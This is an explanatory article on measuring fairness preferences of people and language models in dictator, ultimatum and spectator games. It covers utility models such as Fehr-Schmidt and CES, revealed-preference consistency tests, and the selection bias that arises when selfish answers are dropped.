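# Measuring the fairness values of AI systems in allocation games, and how excluded responses bias the estimates

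## Allocation games, fairness ideals and the selfish answer

An allocation game is an experiment in which someone divides money or goods under fixed rules, and researchers infer from the division what that person cares about. Economists have run these games with people since the early 1980s. More recently, researchers have given the same tasks to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to find out what the models treat as a fair share. In both settings, some players simply keep the money, which reveals very little about their views on fairness. Researchers can drop these answers, count them, or model them as coming from a separate type of player, and this choice can change the conclusion.

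### Two games and a spectator

In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, receives 100 units of money and chooses how many to pass to a recipient, who has no say. A dictator who cares only about money keeps all 100. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022), a review of behaviour in economic games, describes a distribution of gifts with two peaks, one at nothing and one at half. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) combined more than a hundred of these experiments. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) reports Engel's average gift as about 28 units in 100. Few players give close to that amount. One family of models that Engel fitted separates the decision whether to give from the decision how much to give, which suits a distribution with two peaks.

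In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder some of the 100 units, and if the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder who wants only money should accept a single unit, and a proposer who knows this should offer no more. In practice, proposers offer about 40 on average and most responders reject 20 or less, according to *Social preferences across different populations* (2017). An offer of 40 may come from a sense of fairness, or from a proposer who wants as much as possible and expects the responder to reject anything lower. Capraro and colleagues cite evidence that offers usually exceed what proposers believe they need to offer, so fear of rejection is probably not the whole explanation. In the dictator game the second player cannot reject the offer, so the first has no rejection to fear.

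In the spectator task, a third person divides the 100 units between two others and gains nothing from the result. In *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism*, Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden recruited online workers, paired them after they had done the same assignment, and allotted 6 US dollars to one worker in each pair and nothing to the other. About 2,000 spectators in the United States and Norway then each decided whether to move money between the two workers in a pair, who received what the spectator chose. Luck determined the initial earnings in one condition, and productivity determined them in another. In a third condition, luck determined them but redistribution cost money.

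The idea of an impartial spectator goes back to Adam Smith's moral philosophy, as *Context and preferences for equality in the spectator game* notes. But impartial spectators' choices still depend on context. In that study, changing the context alone increased inequality in the divisions spectators chose, raising the Gini coefficient from 0.42 to 0.56 (zero means equal shares).

### What counts as a fair division

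When neither player earned the 100 units, few people would dispute that an equal split is fair. People disagree once the players have produced the money themselves. In *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals* (2007), Cappelen, Hole and colleagues gave 96 Norwegian business students credits to invest before they played a dictator game with the proceeds. Each student chose how much to invest, but a random draw determined whether the investment doubled or quadrupled. Suppose one player invests 200 at the high rate and produces 800, while the other invests 100 at the low rate and produces 200, so they have 1,000 to divide.

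A strict egalitarian holds that each should get 500, however the money came about. A libertarian holds that each should keep what he or she produced, which gives 800 and 200. A liberal egalitarian holds people responsible for their choices but not for their luck, so the shares should follow the investments. The first player made two thirds of the total investment and should get 667; the other should get 333. How far the liberal egalitarian division departs from equality thus depends on how much of the gap came from effort or choice:

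| How the 800/200 gap arose | Strict egalitarian | Liberal egalitarian | Libertarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal investments, unequal rates of return | 500/500 | 500/500 | 800/200 |
| 200 invested at the high rate, 100 at the low rate | 500/500 | 667/333 | 800/200 |
| Investments in the ratio 4 to 1, equal rates | 500/500 | 800/200 | 800/200 |

A researcher can identify the ideal behind a division only if the other ideals imply different divisions in the same case. In the top row, a 500/500 split could come from either kind of egalitarian, and in the bottom row, an 800/200 split could come from a libertarian or a liberal egalitarian. The overlap is less obvious when one player invests 100 at the high rate and the other invests 200 at the low rate. Both produce 400, so strict egalitarians and libertarians agree on an even split, while liberal egalitarians want 267/533.

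Spectator studies use slightly different terms. *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (2025), a study of MBA students, defines an egalitarian as someone who equalises the workers' earnings and a libertarian as someone who leaves them unchanged, in both cases regardless of how the money was earned. A meritocrat redistributes more when luck played a larger part, and equalises fully when luck alone decided the earnings. Meritocrats are similar to liberal egalitarians but differ over talent, since a meritocrat accepts higher pay for a worker who types faster because of natural ability, while a liberal egalitarian does not. Almås and colleagues estimate that egalitarian, meritocratic and libertarian views together describe 87% of their spectators.

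Two further principles depend only on the amounts. The utilitarian principle is to maximise the total, and the Rawlsian principle, named after the philosopher John Rawls, is to maximise the smallest share. With a fixed pool of 1,000, every division has the same total, so all of them satisfy the utilitarian principle equally, and the Rawlsian principle favours an equal split. Choices can distinguish these two principles and equality from one another only when the size of the pool depends on how it is divided. If the options are 400 for each player, 900 and 300, or 600 and 450, someone who wants equality takes the first, someone who wants the largest total takes the second (1,200 in all), and someone who wants the worst-off player to do as well as possible takes the third.

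A dictator game can create the same kind of conflict if the recipient gets more or less than one unit for each unit the dictator gives up. In one such experiment by James Andreoni and John Miller, which Capraro and colleagues review, 22.7% of dictators were perfectly selfish, 14.2% always equalised the payoffs, and 6.2% gave only when the recipient gained more than the dictator gave up. The other 57% did not exactly fit any of these patterns.

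### Stated and revealed preferences

A model's answer to whether pay should follow effort is a stated preference, while the way it divides 1,000 units between a hard worker and a lucky one is a revealed preference, meaning what the choice implies about the chooser's values. Cappelen and colleagues make the standard criticism of surveys, that participants need not show any willingness to act on the ideal they endorse, so the results can be very sensitive to framing. They extend this criticism to experiments where the chooser has no stake.

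Fairness ideals are harder to measure when the person proposing the split has a stake in it. In their game, 31% of proposals left the other player with nothing and 27% were exactly even, and 75 of the 96 students offered less than any of the three ideals required. The students may well have had ideals, but most of the offers show an ideal mixed with a wish for money. Estimating both at once requires a model of how a player trades one against the other.

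Revealed preferences also depend on which options are available and how they are worded. Capraro and colleagues describe an experiment by John List in which about 70% of dictators gave something to the recipient. When List added the option of taking one dollar from the recipient, giving nothing became the most common choice, although only 20% took the dollar. People are also more likely to choose the option with the larger total when it is called "more generous", and the equal option when it is called "more fair". A further worry for language models is that their questionnaire scores often fail to predict their behaviour in interactive tasks, according to findings cited by Lin (2025) in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*.

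### Self-interest without a bank account

A self-interested response is a choice that gives the chooser the largest payoff available, whatever the motive. Even among people, a choice that looks selfish in the data can be made for other reasons. A libertarian whose partner invested nothing will keep the whole pool on principle. Someone who wants the largest combined payoff will also keep it all in a game where each unit loses value when passed to the partner.

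A selfish answer is harder to interpret when it comes from a language model, because the model owns no money and the payoff is a number in a prompt. "Keep 100" has several possible explanations, and the choice alone can't distinguish between them. The model may be continuing the text as a typical player in an economics textbook would. It may be acting for a user whose money it takes this to be, which would be loyalty rather than greed. Or it may have learned in training to favour whichever party the prompt addresses as "you".

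Generosity is just as hard to interpret. Einwiller and colleagues ran dictator games with eight models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 70B, none of which is a frontier model today, and found that most splits centred on 50/50. They consider several explanations, including biases from training, the absence of any self-interest or goals, and a habit of giving the safe, normative answer. If a model cannot want what it is dividing, giving half away is no sacrifice, so the gift is weaker evidence of fairness than the same gift from a student who needs the cash. It is still good evidence of what the model will do with a similar prompt.

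### What counts as a respondent

In a study with people, each person counts as one respondent. A model can answer the same question many times, and its answers may differ because it samples words with some randomness. Einwiller and colleagues wrote ten neutral versions of their instructions and ran each ten times, which gave up to 100 observations per model and setting. These could count as 100 respondents, ten or one, depending on the claim they are used to support.

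Lin distinguishes the unit of observation, a single response, from the experimental unit, the smallest thing the researcher independently samples or varies. The experimental unit is the model in a comparison of several models, the prompt in a study of different wordings, and the run or session in a test of repeatability. Lin warns against pseudoreplication, the error of counting dependent responses as though each came from a separate participant.

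Recent studies have used different units of analysis. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) treats each model as one entity, runs every personality scale 100 times, and takes the mean as the model's trait and the variance as its volatility. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), an audit of six models that give advice on quitting smoking, averages five repetitions for each combination of persona and question and analyses the 48 averages. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) groups each prompt with its paraphrases and all the text generated from them, which in one measurement reduces 195 rows of data to 75 units.

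*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, has 225 short scenarios and 6,750 runs per model. At temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness, repeated runs of a scenario hardly vary, so counting all the runs as independent would make the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

Lin's warning matters most for claims that extend beyond the wordings or models tested. A firm that will use one model with one fixed prompt can reasonably treat new runs of that prompt as independent samples of the behaviour it will get. It can learn much less from those runs about how the model behaves under another prompt, and almost nothing about language models in general.

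### One hundred runs

In a hypothetical example, a model plays a dictator game with 100 units, and the recipient gets three units for every unit the model passes. Researchers run the game 100 times.

| Choice | Model gets | Recipient gets | Runs | Share of all runs | Share after exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 100 | 0 | 40 | 40% | (dropped) |
| Pass 25, for equal payoffs | 75 | 75 | 45 | 45% | 75% |
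| Pass everything, for the largest total | 0 | 300 | 15 | 15% | 25% |

The researchers want to know which idea of fairness the model follows. The 40 runs in which it keeps everything seem to show none, so the researchers exclude those runs and report 75% support for equality. If they had included them, they would have reported 45%. Both calculations are correct. The model splits equally in 45% of all runs and in 75% of the runs in which it shares anything.

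If the 60 sharing choices reflect the ideals behind them, the share of runs in which the model regards equality as right could be anywhere from 45% to 85%. It is 45% if none of the 40 selfish runs involved an egalitarian ideal that money outweighed, and 85% if all of them did. Neither figure therefore measures this share directly. The 75% figure is a good estimate only if the model regards equality as right equally often in selfish and sharing runs, and nothing in the table supports that assumption.

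The choice of respondent also matters here. Suppose the 100 runs came from ten wordings with ten runs each. If the 40 selfish answers were all the runs of four wordings, excluding them removes those four prompts, and the result describes only the other six. If they were instead four of the ten runs under every wording, that would suggest the model's answers vary between runs whatever the wording. A model treated as a single respondent cannot be a self-interested type, meaning a decision-maker that gives no weight to others in any of its choices, because it shared in 60 of its runs.

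Anyone who lets such a system allocate resources needs to know which figure applies. If a company has the model divide a budget between the model's own department and another, in a situation that resembles the game, the relevant figures are 45% for choosing equality and 40% for leaving the other department with nothing. If the model divides bonuses among staff instead, it has no share to keep, so it would have to choose differently in those 40 runs. If it chose equality in all of them, its total for equality would be 85%. If it chose the largest total in all of them, it would choose equality 45% of the time and the largest total 55%. The company cannot work out which result to expect from the 75% figure alone.

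The principle a system applies can also change how much there is to divide. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022) describes an experiment in which people paid into a common fund that was shared out under strict egalitarian, libertarian or liberal egalitarian rules. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, which based payouts on how much players gave relative to their means, the poorer players quickly learned to contribute, but the richest player's contributions did not rise, which left less in the fund.

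People may also judge an offer more harshly when it comes from a machine. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 2,658 people in Britain and the United States to judge divisions of money made by a person or by a language model acting on a person's behalf. In the dictator game, they rated the model's offers as less appropriate than the same offers from a person, and in the ultimatum game, they thought it more acceptable to reject an offer from a model.

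## From choices to fairness parameters

Economists use a utility function, a formula that scores every possible division of money, to infer a chooser's values from the divisions they choose. They assume the chooser picks the division with the highest score, then look for parameter values, such as a weight on the other player's payoff, under which the chosen divisions would score highest. Four formulas recur in this research, and under each, a choice to keep everything leaves some fairness parameter unknown. In the formulas, x is the chooser's payoff and y is the other player's. The original papers reuse Greek letters, so α and β mean different things in different formulas.

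### Envy and guilt

Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, published in 1999, assume that some people dislike unequal payoffs, and dislike them more when they are the ones with less. For two players, their formula is:

U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

Here α measures envy, the chooser's loss for each unit they are behind, and β measures guilt, their loss for each unit they are ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, less than 1, and no greater than α. They consider β = 1 implausible because someone with that value would throw away a dollar just to shrink a lead by a dollar.

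Suppose a dictator with 100 units passes s of them, up to half. The dictator keeps 100 − s and is ahead by 100 − 2s, so:

U = (100 − s) − β(100 − 2s) = 100(1 − β) + (2β − 1)s

Each unit passed, up to an even split, changes the dictator's utility by 2β − 1. With β = 0.4, keeping everything gives a utility of 60 and an even split gives 50, so the dictator keeps everything. With β = 0.6, the utilities are 40 and 50, so the dictator splits evenly. Passing more than half always lowers utility, because the dictator gives up more money and also envies the recipient.

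Keeping everything therefore shows only that the guilt parameter β is below one half (at exactly one half, the dictator is indifferent). Dictators with β = 0 and β = 0.49 make the same choice. This choice does not identify envy, because a dictator who keeps everything never has less than the recipient.

Researchers can narrow the range for guilt by changing what a passed unit is worth. If the recipient gets k units for each unit passed, the dictator keeps everything when β is below 1/(1 + k). In the earlier example of 100 runs, where k was 3, the 40 selfish runs imply guilt below 0.25. The bound moves towards zero as k increases, but no finite set of such games can show that guilt is exactly zero.

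To measure envy (α), researchers have to offer choices that could leave the chooser with less than the other player. An ultimatum responder who accepts 30 of 100 units gets a utility of 30 − 40α, against 0 for rejecting, so a rejection implies that α is above 0.75. In *Social preferences or moral concerns*, Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025) add a moral term to the formula, for how the chooser would fare if everyone acted the same way, and estimate three types of player from existing experimental data. Their estimates imply that two of the types would reject some positive offers. One of the two gives away a substantial share as dictator, and the other gives nothing. A dictator who keeps everything may therefore be willing to lose money to stop someone else from getting more, unlike a player who cares only about money.

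The linear form also predicts choices that are too extreme. To match the offers people make in ultimatum games, Fehr and Schmidt assume that 60% of people have β of 0.25 or less and 40% have β = 0.6. The model then predicts that in a dictator game, the first group will keep everything and the second will give half. But in an experiment they cite, about 60% of dictators gave more than nothing and less than half. Fehr and Schmidt accept that the data refute the prediction, and point out that intermediate gifts become possible if guilt rises more than proportionally with the dictator's lead over the recipient.

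### Weights for being ahead and behind

A responder who rejects a low offer reduces inequality and also punishes the proposer, so ultimatum games cannot easily separate a dislike of inequality from a wish to retaliate. Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, published in 2002, made this criticism and ran 29 simpler games with 467 participants. Their formula puts one weight on the other player's payoff when the chooser is ahead, and another when the chooser is behind. Calling these weights w and v (they write ρ and σ):

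U = (1 − w)x + wy when the chooser is ahead

U = (1 − v)x + vy when the chooser is behind

A further parameter lowers both weights if the other player has misbehaved. It plays no part in a dictator game.

The formula for envy and guilt is a special case. Rearranging x − β(x − y) gives (1 − β)x + βy, so w equals the guilt parameter β, and the same step shows that v is the envy parameter with a minus sign. Fehr and Schmidt therefore rule out goodwill towards people who are better off, which Charness and Rabin allow. A chooser with v = 0.2 would accept 45 instead of 50 to raise the other player from 50 to 90, because 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 90 = 54, while the equal split is worth only 50. A chooser with any degree of envy would refuse. Charness and Rabin found that about half of their participants made sacrifices that increased inequality when the sacrifice was small and raised the total payoff.

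The difference matters for the 100 runs. The 15 that passed everything make no sense under envy and guilt, because they left the model far behind the recipient. If v is never larger than w, as Charness and Rabin's main cases assume, the three answers correspond to three ranges of the weights:

| Choice | Weight when ahead (w) | Weight when behind (v) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything (100 and 0) | below 0.25 | below 0.25, sign unknown |
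| Pass 25 (75 and 75) | above 0.25 | below 0.25 |
| Pass everything (0 and 300) | above 0.25 | above 0.25 |

The limit on v in the first row comes entirely from the assumption that v does not exceed w. The selfish runs give no direct evidence of how the model would treat someone richer than itself.

Capraro and colleagues report that positive weights in both positions can account for 97% of the choices in these experiments, compared with 75% for inequality aversion and 68% for pure self-interest. Selfish choices probably make up much of the 97%, since a dictator with very small positive weights also keeps everything. The figure is good evidence against envy as a general motive, but weaker evidence that most people care much about the total payoff.

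### Equality and efficiency

The first two formulas are linear, so the best choice always sits at a corner or at equal payoffs. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, wanted a formula that allowed choices in between. In their dictator games with varying exchange rates, 176 economics students divided tokens. With 40 tokens, students passed 8 on average when each point for the recipient cost them three points, and 12.8 when it cost a third of a point. To describe the students who fitted no simple rule, they used a function with constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

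U = [αx^ρ + (1 − α)y^ρ]^(1/ρ)

In this formula α is the weight on the chooser's own payoff, from 0 to 1. The parameter ρ, which is at most 1, describes how the chooser trades equality against efficiency. At ρ = 1 the chooser maximises a weighted sum of the payoffs, which is equivalent to maximising their total when α is one half. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, the chooser cares increasingly about the smaller payoff, approaching the Rawlsian principle of making it as large as possible.

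If p is what the chooser gives up for each unit the recipient gains, then for ρ below 1 the best division satisfies:

x/y = [αp/(1 − α)]^(1/(1 − ρ))

Andreoni and Miller estimated α and ρ for three groups of students, and Capraro and colleagues list the values. Putting them into the equation shows how many of 100 units a member of each group should pass:

| Group | α | ρ | Units passed if each is worth 1 to the recipient | Units passed if each is worth 3 |
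|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly selfish | 0.758 | 0.621 | 5 | 23 |
| Weakly Rawlsian | 0.654 | −0.350 | 38 | 32 |
| Weakly utilitarian | 0.576 | 0.669 | 28 | 78 |

The chooser's response to the price of giving identifies ρ. When this price falls, the weakly utilitarian chooser gives much more because each unit does more good, while the weakly Rawlsian chooser gives slightly less because fewer units are enough to keep the recipient's payoff in balance with the chooser's. An experiment that offers only one exchange rate cannot separate α from ρ.

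For a perfectly selfish chooser, α = 1, and the formula becomes:

U = [1 · x^ρ + 0 · y^ρ]^(1/ρ) = x

The parameter ρ has dropped out, so every value of ρ predicts the same choices. If a statistics program still prints an estimate of ρ for such a chooser, that estimate comes from the program's starting values or other assumptions.

A single selfish answer doesn't establish that α is close to 1. A chooser with ρ = 1 and α = 0.51 keeps everything when units trade one for one, because a unit is worth 0.51 in its own hands and 0.49 in the recipient's. If the recipient gets two units for each one passed, passing a unit is worth 0.98, and the same chooser gives everything away. Researchers need selfish answers at several exchange rates before they can conclude that α is near 1, and even then they can say almost nothing about ρ.

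Estimates for people who are mostly but not entirely selfish have a different problem. *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* warns that people use inefficiency as an excuse for keeping money. A dictator who stops giving when giving becomes wasteful looks like someone who values efficiency, so the CES estimates may overstate concern for efficiency among more selfish participants. The study avoids this problem by using spectators.

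*Individual Preferences for Giving* (Fisman, Kariv and Markovits, 2007) distinguishes preferences for giving, which concern the trade-off between oneself and others, from social preferences, which concern the trade-off between other people. The study added a three-person game to tell the two apart. Even a precise estimate of ρ from a two-player game might therefore not predict how the same chooser would divide money between two strangers.

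### Distance from a fairness ideal

None of the formulas so far takes account of how the money came about. Cappelen and colleagues therefore let the fair division depend on what each player invested and produced. If X is the total to divide and m is the amount the chooser regards as his or her own fair share, utility is:

V = γx − β(x − m)²/(2X)

The first term is the value of money to the chooser. The second is the cost of departing from the ideal, which grows with the square of the distance. Utility is highest where one more unit of money adds as much as the extra unfairness takes away, which means γ = β(x − m)/X. Solving for x and dividing by X gives the share the chooser keeps:

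x/X = m/X + γ/β

The chosen share is the ideal share plus a self-interest term, γ/β, as long as the result does not exceed the whole pool. The term is the same in every game because the penalty for unfairness is divided by the pool size, X. Capraro and colleagues leave out that division when they restate the formula, so in their version the chooser would take a fixed sum above the ideal amount, however large the pool.

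The published estimates give a self-interest term of about 0.13 for the participant with the median weight on fairness. If this person has 1,000 to divide and considers an even split fair, they would prefer to keep 630 and offer 370. Participants made offers in multiples of 50, so the nearest offer is 350, which is the figure Cappelen and colleagues report.

One choice is not enough to separate a player's fairness ideal from self-interest. Consider again the player who made two thirds of the investment and produced 800 of a pool of 1,000. If this player keeps 800, he or she could be a libertarian who takes nothing extra, a liberal egalitarian with a self-interest term of 0.13, or a strict egalitarian with a term of 0.30. A second game between players with equal investments and equal returns distinguishes these cases, because every ideal then prescribes 500. If the same player keeps 630 there,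 the self-interest term is 0.13. Subtracting 130 from the 800 kept in the first game leaves 670, close to the liberal egalitarian share of 667.

The method fails when the player keeps all 1,000 in both games. A player keeps everything whenever γ/β is at least 1 − m/X, and the size of that threshold depends on the ideal:

| Ideal | Threshold if the chooser produced 800 | Threshold if the chooser produced 200 |
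|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Libertarian | 0.20 | 0.80 |

A sufficiently self-interested player will keep everything whichever of the three ideals they hold, and Cappelen and colleagues estimate that about 35% of their participants gave fairness too little weight to compromise. A selfish answer still gives a little information about the player's ideal. If self-interest is equally strong among holders of each ideal, a big producer who keeps everything is more likely to be a libertarian, because a libertarian needs less self-interest to do so. The same answer from a small producer is more likely to come from a strict egalitarian. Dropping selfish answers therefore removes holders of some ideals more often than others, which is one way that exclusion biases the estimates.

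### Noise in repeated answers

People don't always choose the option that scores highest. Two of Cappelen and colleagues' participants made choices that the formula could not explain under any of the three ideals. To allow for this, the researchers used a random utility model, which adds a random term to the score of each option every time someone chooses. A common assumption about how those terms vary leads to a simple rule for the probability of choosing option i:

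P(i) = exp(Vᵢ) / (sum of exp(V) over all options)

Higher-scoring options are more likely to be chosen, and options with nearly equal scores are about equally likely. The estimates imply that the participant with the median weight on fairness would offer 350 about 28% of the time, 400 about 27%, and 300 about 17%. This participant would offer exactly half only 5% of the time, although half is what they consider fair.

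Noise matters even more with a language model that answers the same question many times. Suppose a model can either keep all 100 units or split them evenly, and it keeps everything in 60 runs and splits evenly in 40. It may have a selfish mode and an egalitarian one. Or its guilt could be fixed at 0.4, so that keeping everything always scores 60 and splitting evenly scores 50, with random terms making it pick the lower-scoring option fairly often. If we multiply the scores by 0.04 to scale them relative to the noise, the rule above gives an even split in 40% of runs, as observed.

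Researchers can tell these explanations apart by enlarging the pool. With 1,000 units, the gap between the two scores grows from 10 to 100. A model with fixed guilt would then split evenly in only about 2% of runs, while a model with two modes would still do so in 40%. This comparison assumes that the noise stays the same size as the pool grows, which may not hold for a language model. Varying the exchange rate as well would make the test more convincing.

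Variation between runs also depends on the experimenter's settings, such as temperature. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5-Turbo, which OpenAI has since replaced, sets of 25 budget choices at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. A researcher who looked only at repeated runs at temperature 0 would conclude that the model had a very strong preference, even though a small change of wording could produce a different answer. The model's choices became much less consistent when the researchers stated the same prices in points per unit instead of units per point. Estimates of noise should therefore include variation between wordings as well as variation between runs.

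The statistical model also needs an assumption about what stays constant. Cappelen and colleagues hold each participant's ideal and weight on fairness fixed across that person's choices and draw new random terms for each choice. For a language model, researchers could assume that the ideal is constant across all prompts, within one wording, or only within a single run. Each assumption would give a different estimate from the same answers.

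### Consistency

Before fitting a formula, researchers can check whether any sensible utility function could explain the choices. The usual test is the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). If someone chooses outcome A when B was available, A is revealed preferred to B. If B is also revealed preferred to C, then A ranks above C. GARP requires that when A ranks above B, directly or through such a chain, the person never chooses B in a game where they could have had A with some of the budget left over. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) explains the theorem by Sydney Afriat that justifies the test: choices from budgets satisfy GARP exactly when some continuous, increasing utility function with diminishing returns could have produced them.

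Suppose a model splits 100 units evenly when each is worth one unit to the recipient. In a second game it has 70 units, each worth three to the recipient, and it keeps them all. In the first game it could have kept 70 and given the recipient nothing, with 30 units left over, so its choice implies that it prefers 50 each to 70 for itself and nothing for the recipient. In the second game, 50 each would have taken 66.7 units, leaving 3.3, but the model kept all 70. This implies the opposite preference, so no increasing utility function can explain both choices.

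The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) measures how serious such a violation is. It is the largest fraction, up to 1, by which researchers can multiply every budget in the comparisons to remove the contradictions. In the example it is 66.7/70, or about 0.95. Andreoni and Miller took 0.95 as the lowest acceptable score, though they note that the theory does not imply a threshold. Only three of their 176 students scored below 0.95. A CCEI of 1 does not quite guarantee that choices satisfy GARP. Fourteen students violated at least one consistency axiom but scored 1, because a tiny change in one choice would have removed the violation.

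Perfectly selfish choices always pass the test. If such a chooser's decisions rank A above B, then A gives the chooser at least as much money as B. B gave the chooser the most money available in its own game, so A could not have been available in that game with money left over. All of the choices maximize the utility function U = x.

Some rigid habits also pass the consistency test. A model that always gives away half of its units, whatever they are worth to the recipient, behaves like a CES chooser with α = 0.5 and ρ close to 0. According to Andrews, GPT-3.5's consistency scores averaged above 0.997 in each of the four areas that Chen and colleagues tested, including dividing money with another person. Such scores show that the choices were orderly, but a model that kept everything or always gave away half would score just as well. Andrews makes the general point that a system can consistently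 pursue any objective, including a terrible one.

Andreoni and Miller also checked that their games could detect inconsistent choices. Simulated players who chose at random violated the axioms 78% of the time with eight budgets and 95% of the time with eleven. But Andreoni and Miller point out that if every real participant had chosen only extremes, such as keeping everything, the data would have provided little evidence about consistency, however well the test detected random choices.

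Consistency scores also depend on which answers researchers keep. In the example with 100 and 70 units, the first choice follows a simple rule of equality and the second a simple rule of self-interest, and the violation appears only when researchers analyse the two choices together. If they discard the second answer because it looks selfish, the score rises from 0.95 to 1, and a model that switches between two rules appears consistently egalitarian.

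## How dropping selfish answers biases an estimate

When researchers drop selfish answers, the remaining answers may reflect different fairness ideals from the dropped ones. The resulting error is called selection bias. Its size depends on how many answers are dropped and how much the ideals behind them differ from the rest. Researchers can count the dropped answers, but they usually can't observe the ideals behind them.

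### The size of the bias

Suppose researchers want to know what share of all answers has an egalitarian ideal behind it. Call this true share T. They exclude a fraction e of the answers. The egalitarian share is K among the answers they keep and D among the answers they drop. The true share is the average of K and D, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

T = (1 − e)K + eD

Subtracting T from K gives the bias:

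K − T = e(K − D)

The bias is the fraction of answers excluded times the difference between the mean of the kept answers and the mean of the excluded ones. The same formula holds for the mean of any parameter, such as guilt.

In the earlier example of 100 runs, e is 0.4 and K is 75%. If half of the selfish runs had an underlying egalitarian ideal, D is 50% and the reported figure is 10 percentage points too high. If 90% of them did, it is 6 points too low. The researchers observe e and K but not D, so they can't tell from the data whether the reported figure is too high or too low.

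Collecting more answers doesn't remove the bias. Suppose the true share is 65% but the estimate from the kept runs is 75%. With 60 kept runs, the 95% confidence interval is 64% to 86%, which just includes the true share. With 10,000 runs, of which the researchers keep 6,000, the interval narrows to 74% to 76%, but the estimate is still 10 points too high.

Dropping selfish answers biases the estimated share of egalitarians unless egalitarians are as likely as everyone else to give selfish answers. If exclusion keeps 80% of egalitarians' answers and only 40% of everyone else's, it doubles the odds that an answer comes from an egalitarian. A population split evenly between the two groups would then look two-thirds egalitarian.

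### Ideals that favour the chooser

Selfishness and ideals can become linked even when people with different ideals are equally self-interested. Suppose pairs of players each divide 1,000, of which one player produced 800 and the other 200. Half of the players in each position are strict egalitarians and half are libertarians. Each player wants to keep the share they consider fair plus a self-interest term, as in Cappelen and colleagues' formula. Here that term is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 0.6 of the pool, whatever the player's ideal.

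By the thresholds worked out earlier, a libertarian who produced 800 keeps everything if this term is at least 0.2, which is true of two thirds of them. An egalitarian keeps everything if it is at least 0.5, which is true of only one sixth of them. Among players who produced 200, one sixth of the egalitarians again keep everything, but none of the libertarians do, because their threshold is 0.8 and none of them reach it.

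With 600 players in each position, and supposing that researchers can identify the ideal of anyone who shares, exclusion has this effect:

| Amount the player produced | Egalitarians left | Libertarians left | Egalitarian share after exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 250 of 300 | 100 of 300 | 71.4% |
| 200 | 250 of 300 | 300 of 300 | 45.5% |
| Both groups | 500 of 600 | 400 of 600 | 55.6% |

The true share is 50% in every row. A researcher who compared the first two rows would conclude that high contributors favour equality against their own interest, even though exclusion alone produced the difference.

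The errors in the two groups partly offset each other. Cappelen and colleagues point out that every ideal prescribes the same average offer, because any amount it awards one player comes from the other. The offset would be exact if the self-interest term were spread evenly from 0 to 1. Researchers would then keep 20% of libertarians' answers in one position and 80% in the other, for an average of 50%, the same share they would keep of egalitarians' answers. Other distributions give different results, so researchers can't rely on pooling the two groups to remove the bias.

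The bias also shrinks if most selfish players are so self-interested that they would keep everything whichever fairness ideal they held. Cappelen and colleagues estimate that self-interest varies very widely among players. If we apply their estimated distribution to the same case and ignore random noise, excluding selfish answers would put the share of egalitarians at 54% among high contributors, 48% among low contributors and 51% overall. These estimates err in the same directions as before, but by much less.

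The experimental data also give a rough check on the pooled bias. In the constructed case, 25% of players keep everything, compared with 17% if both had produced equal amounts. In the experiment, about 30% kept everything, both when the players were identical and when they differed. This suggests that the errors largely cancelled. But only 44 proposals came from identical pairs, so sampling error alone could move that rate by about 14 points in either direction. The comparison also doesn't measure the bias for high and low contributors separately.

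### Keeping everything for the sake of the total

A choice that looks selfish can also come from a concern for efficiency. In one of Andreoni and Miller's games, students divided 40 tokens, each worth three points if kept and one point if passed. Keeping all 40 gave the student 120 points and the recipient nothing. To equalize payoffs, the student had to pass 30 tokens, which left both players with 30 points and halved the total. A student who wanted the largest total would therefore keep everything, just as a selfish student would.

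Across all the games, 36 students followed an unselfish rule exactly: 25 always equalised the payoffs, and 11 (31%) gave the tokens to whoever gained most from them. If researchers had used only the game with 40 tokens and dropped everyone who kept them all, they would have removed those 11 students along with the selfish ones, and support for equality would have appeared to be 100%.

Researchers can avoid this problem by varying the exchange rate and dropping only people who keep everything at every rate. When tokens were worth the same to both players, every division gave the same total, and six of the 11 efficiency-minded students kept all their tokens. When a passed token was worth three points and a kept token one, the efficiency-minded students passed everything, while the selfish students still kept everything. The rule still removes people who hold an ideal but give it too little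 weight to act on it.

The available options also affect which answers count as selfish. In the experiment by John List that Capraro and colleagues review, giving nothing was the most profitable choice in the ordinary game, but taking a dollar from the recipient was more profitable when dictators were allowed to do so. A rule that drops the most profitable answer would remove about 30% of dictators from the first game but only 20% from the second, even though dictators were less generous in the second.

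### Guilt below one half

In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, whether someone gives a selfish answer depends on their guilt parameter, which is what researchers want to measure. In a game where units trade one for one, only people with a guilt parameter of at least 0.5 remain after the selfish answers are dropped. The average in the remaining sample therefore can't be below 0.5, even if almost everyone in the population feels no guilt.

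The error can be large. Fehr and Schmidt assume that 60% of people have a guilt parameter of 0.25 or below and the rest have 0.6, which makes the average at most 0.39. Dropping the selfish answers raises it to 0.6.

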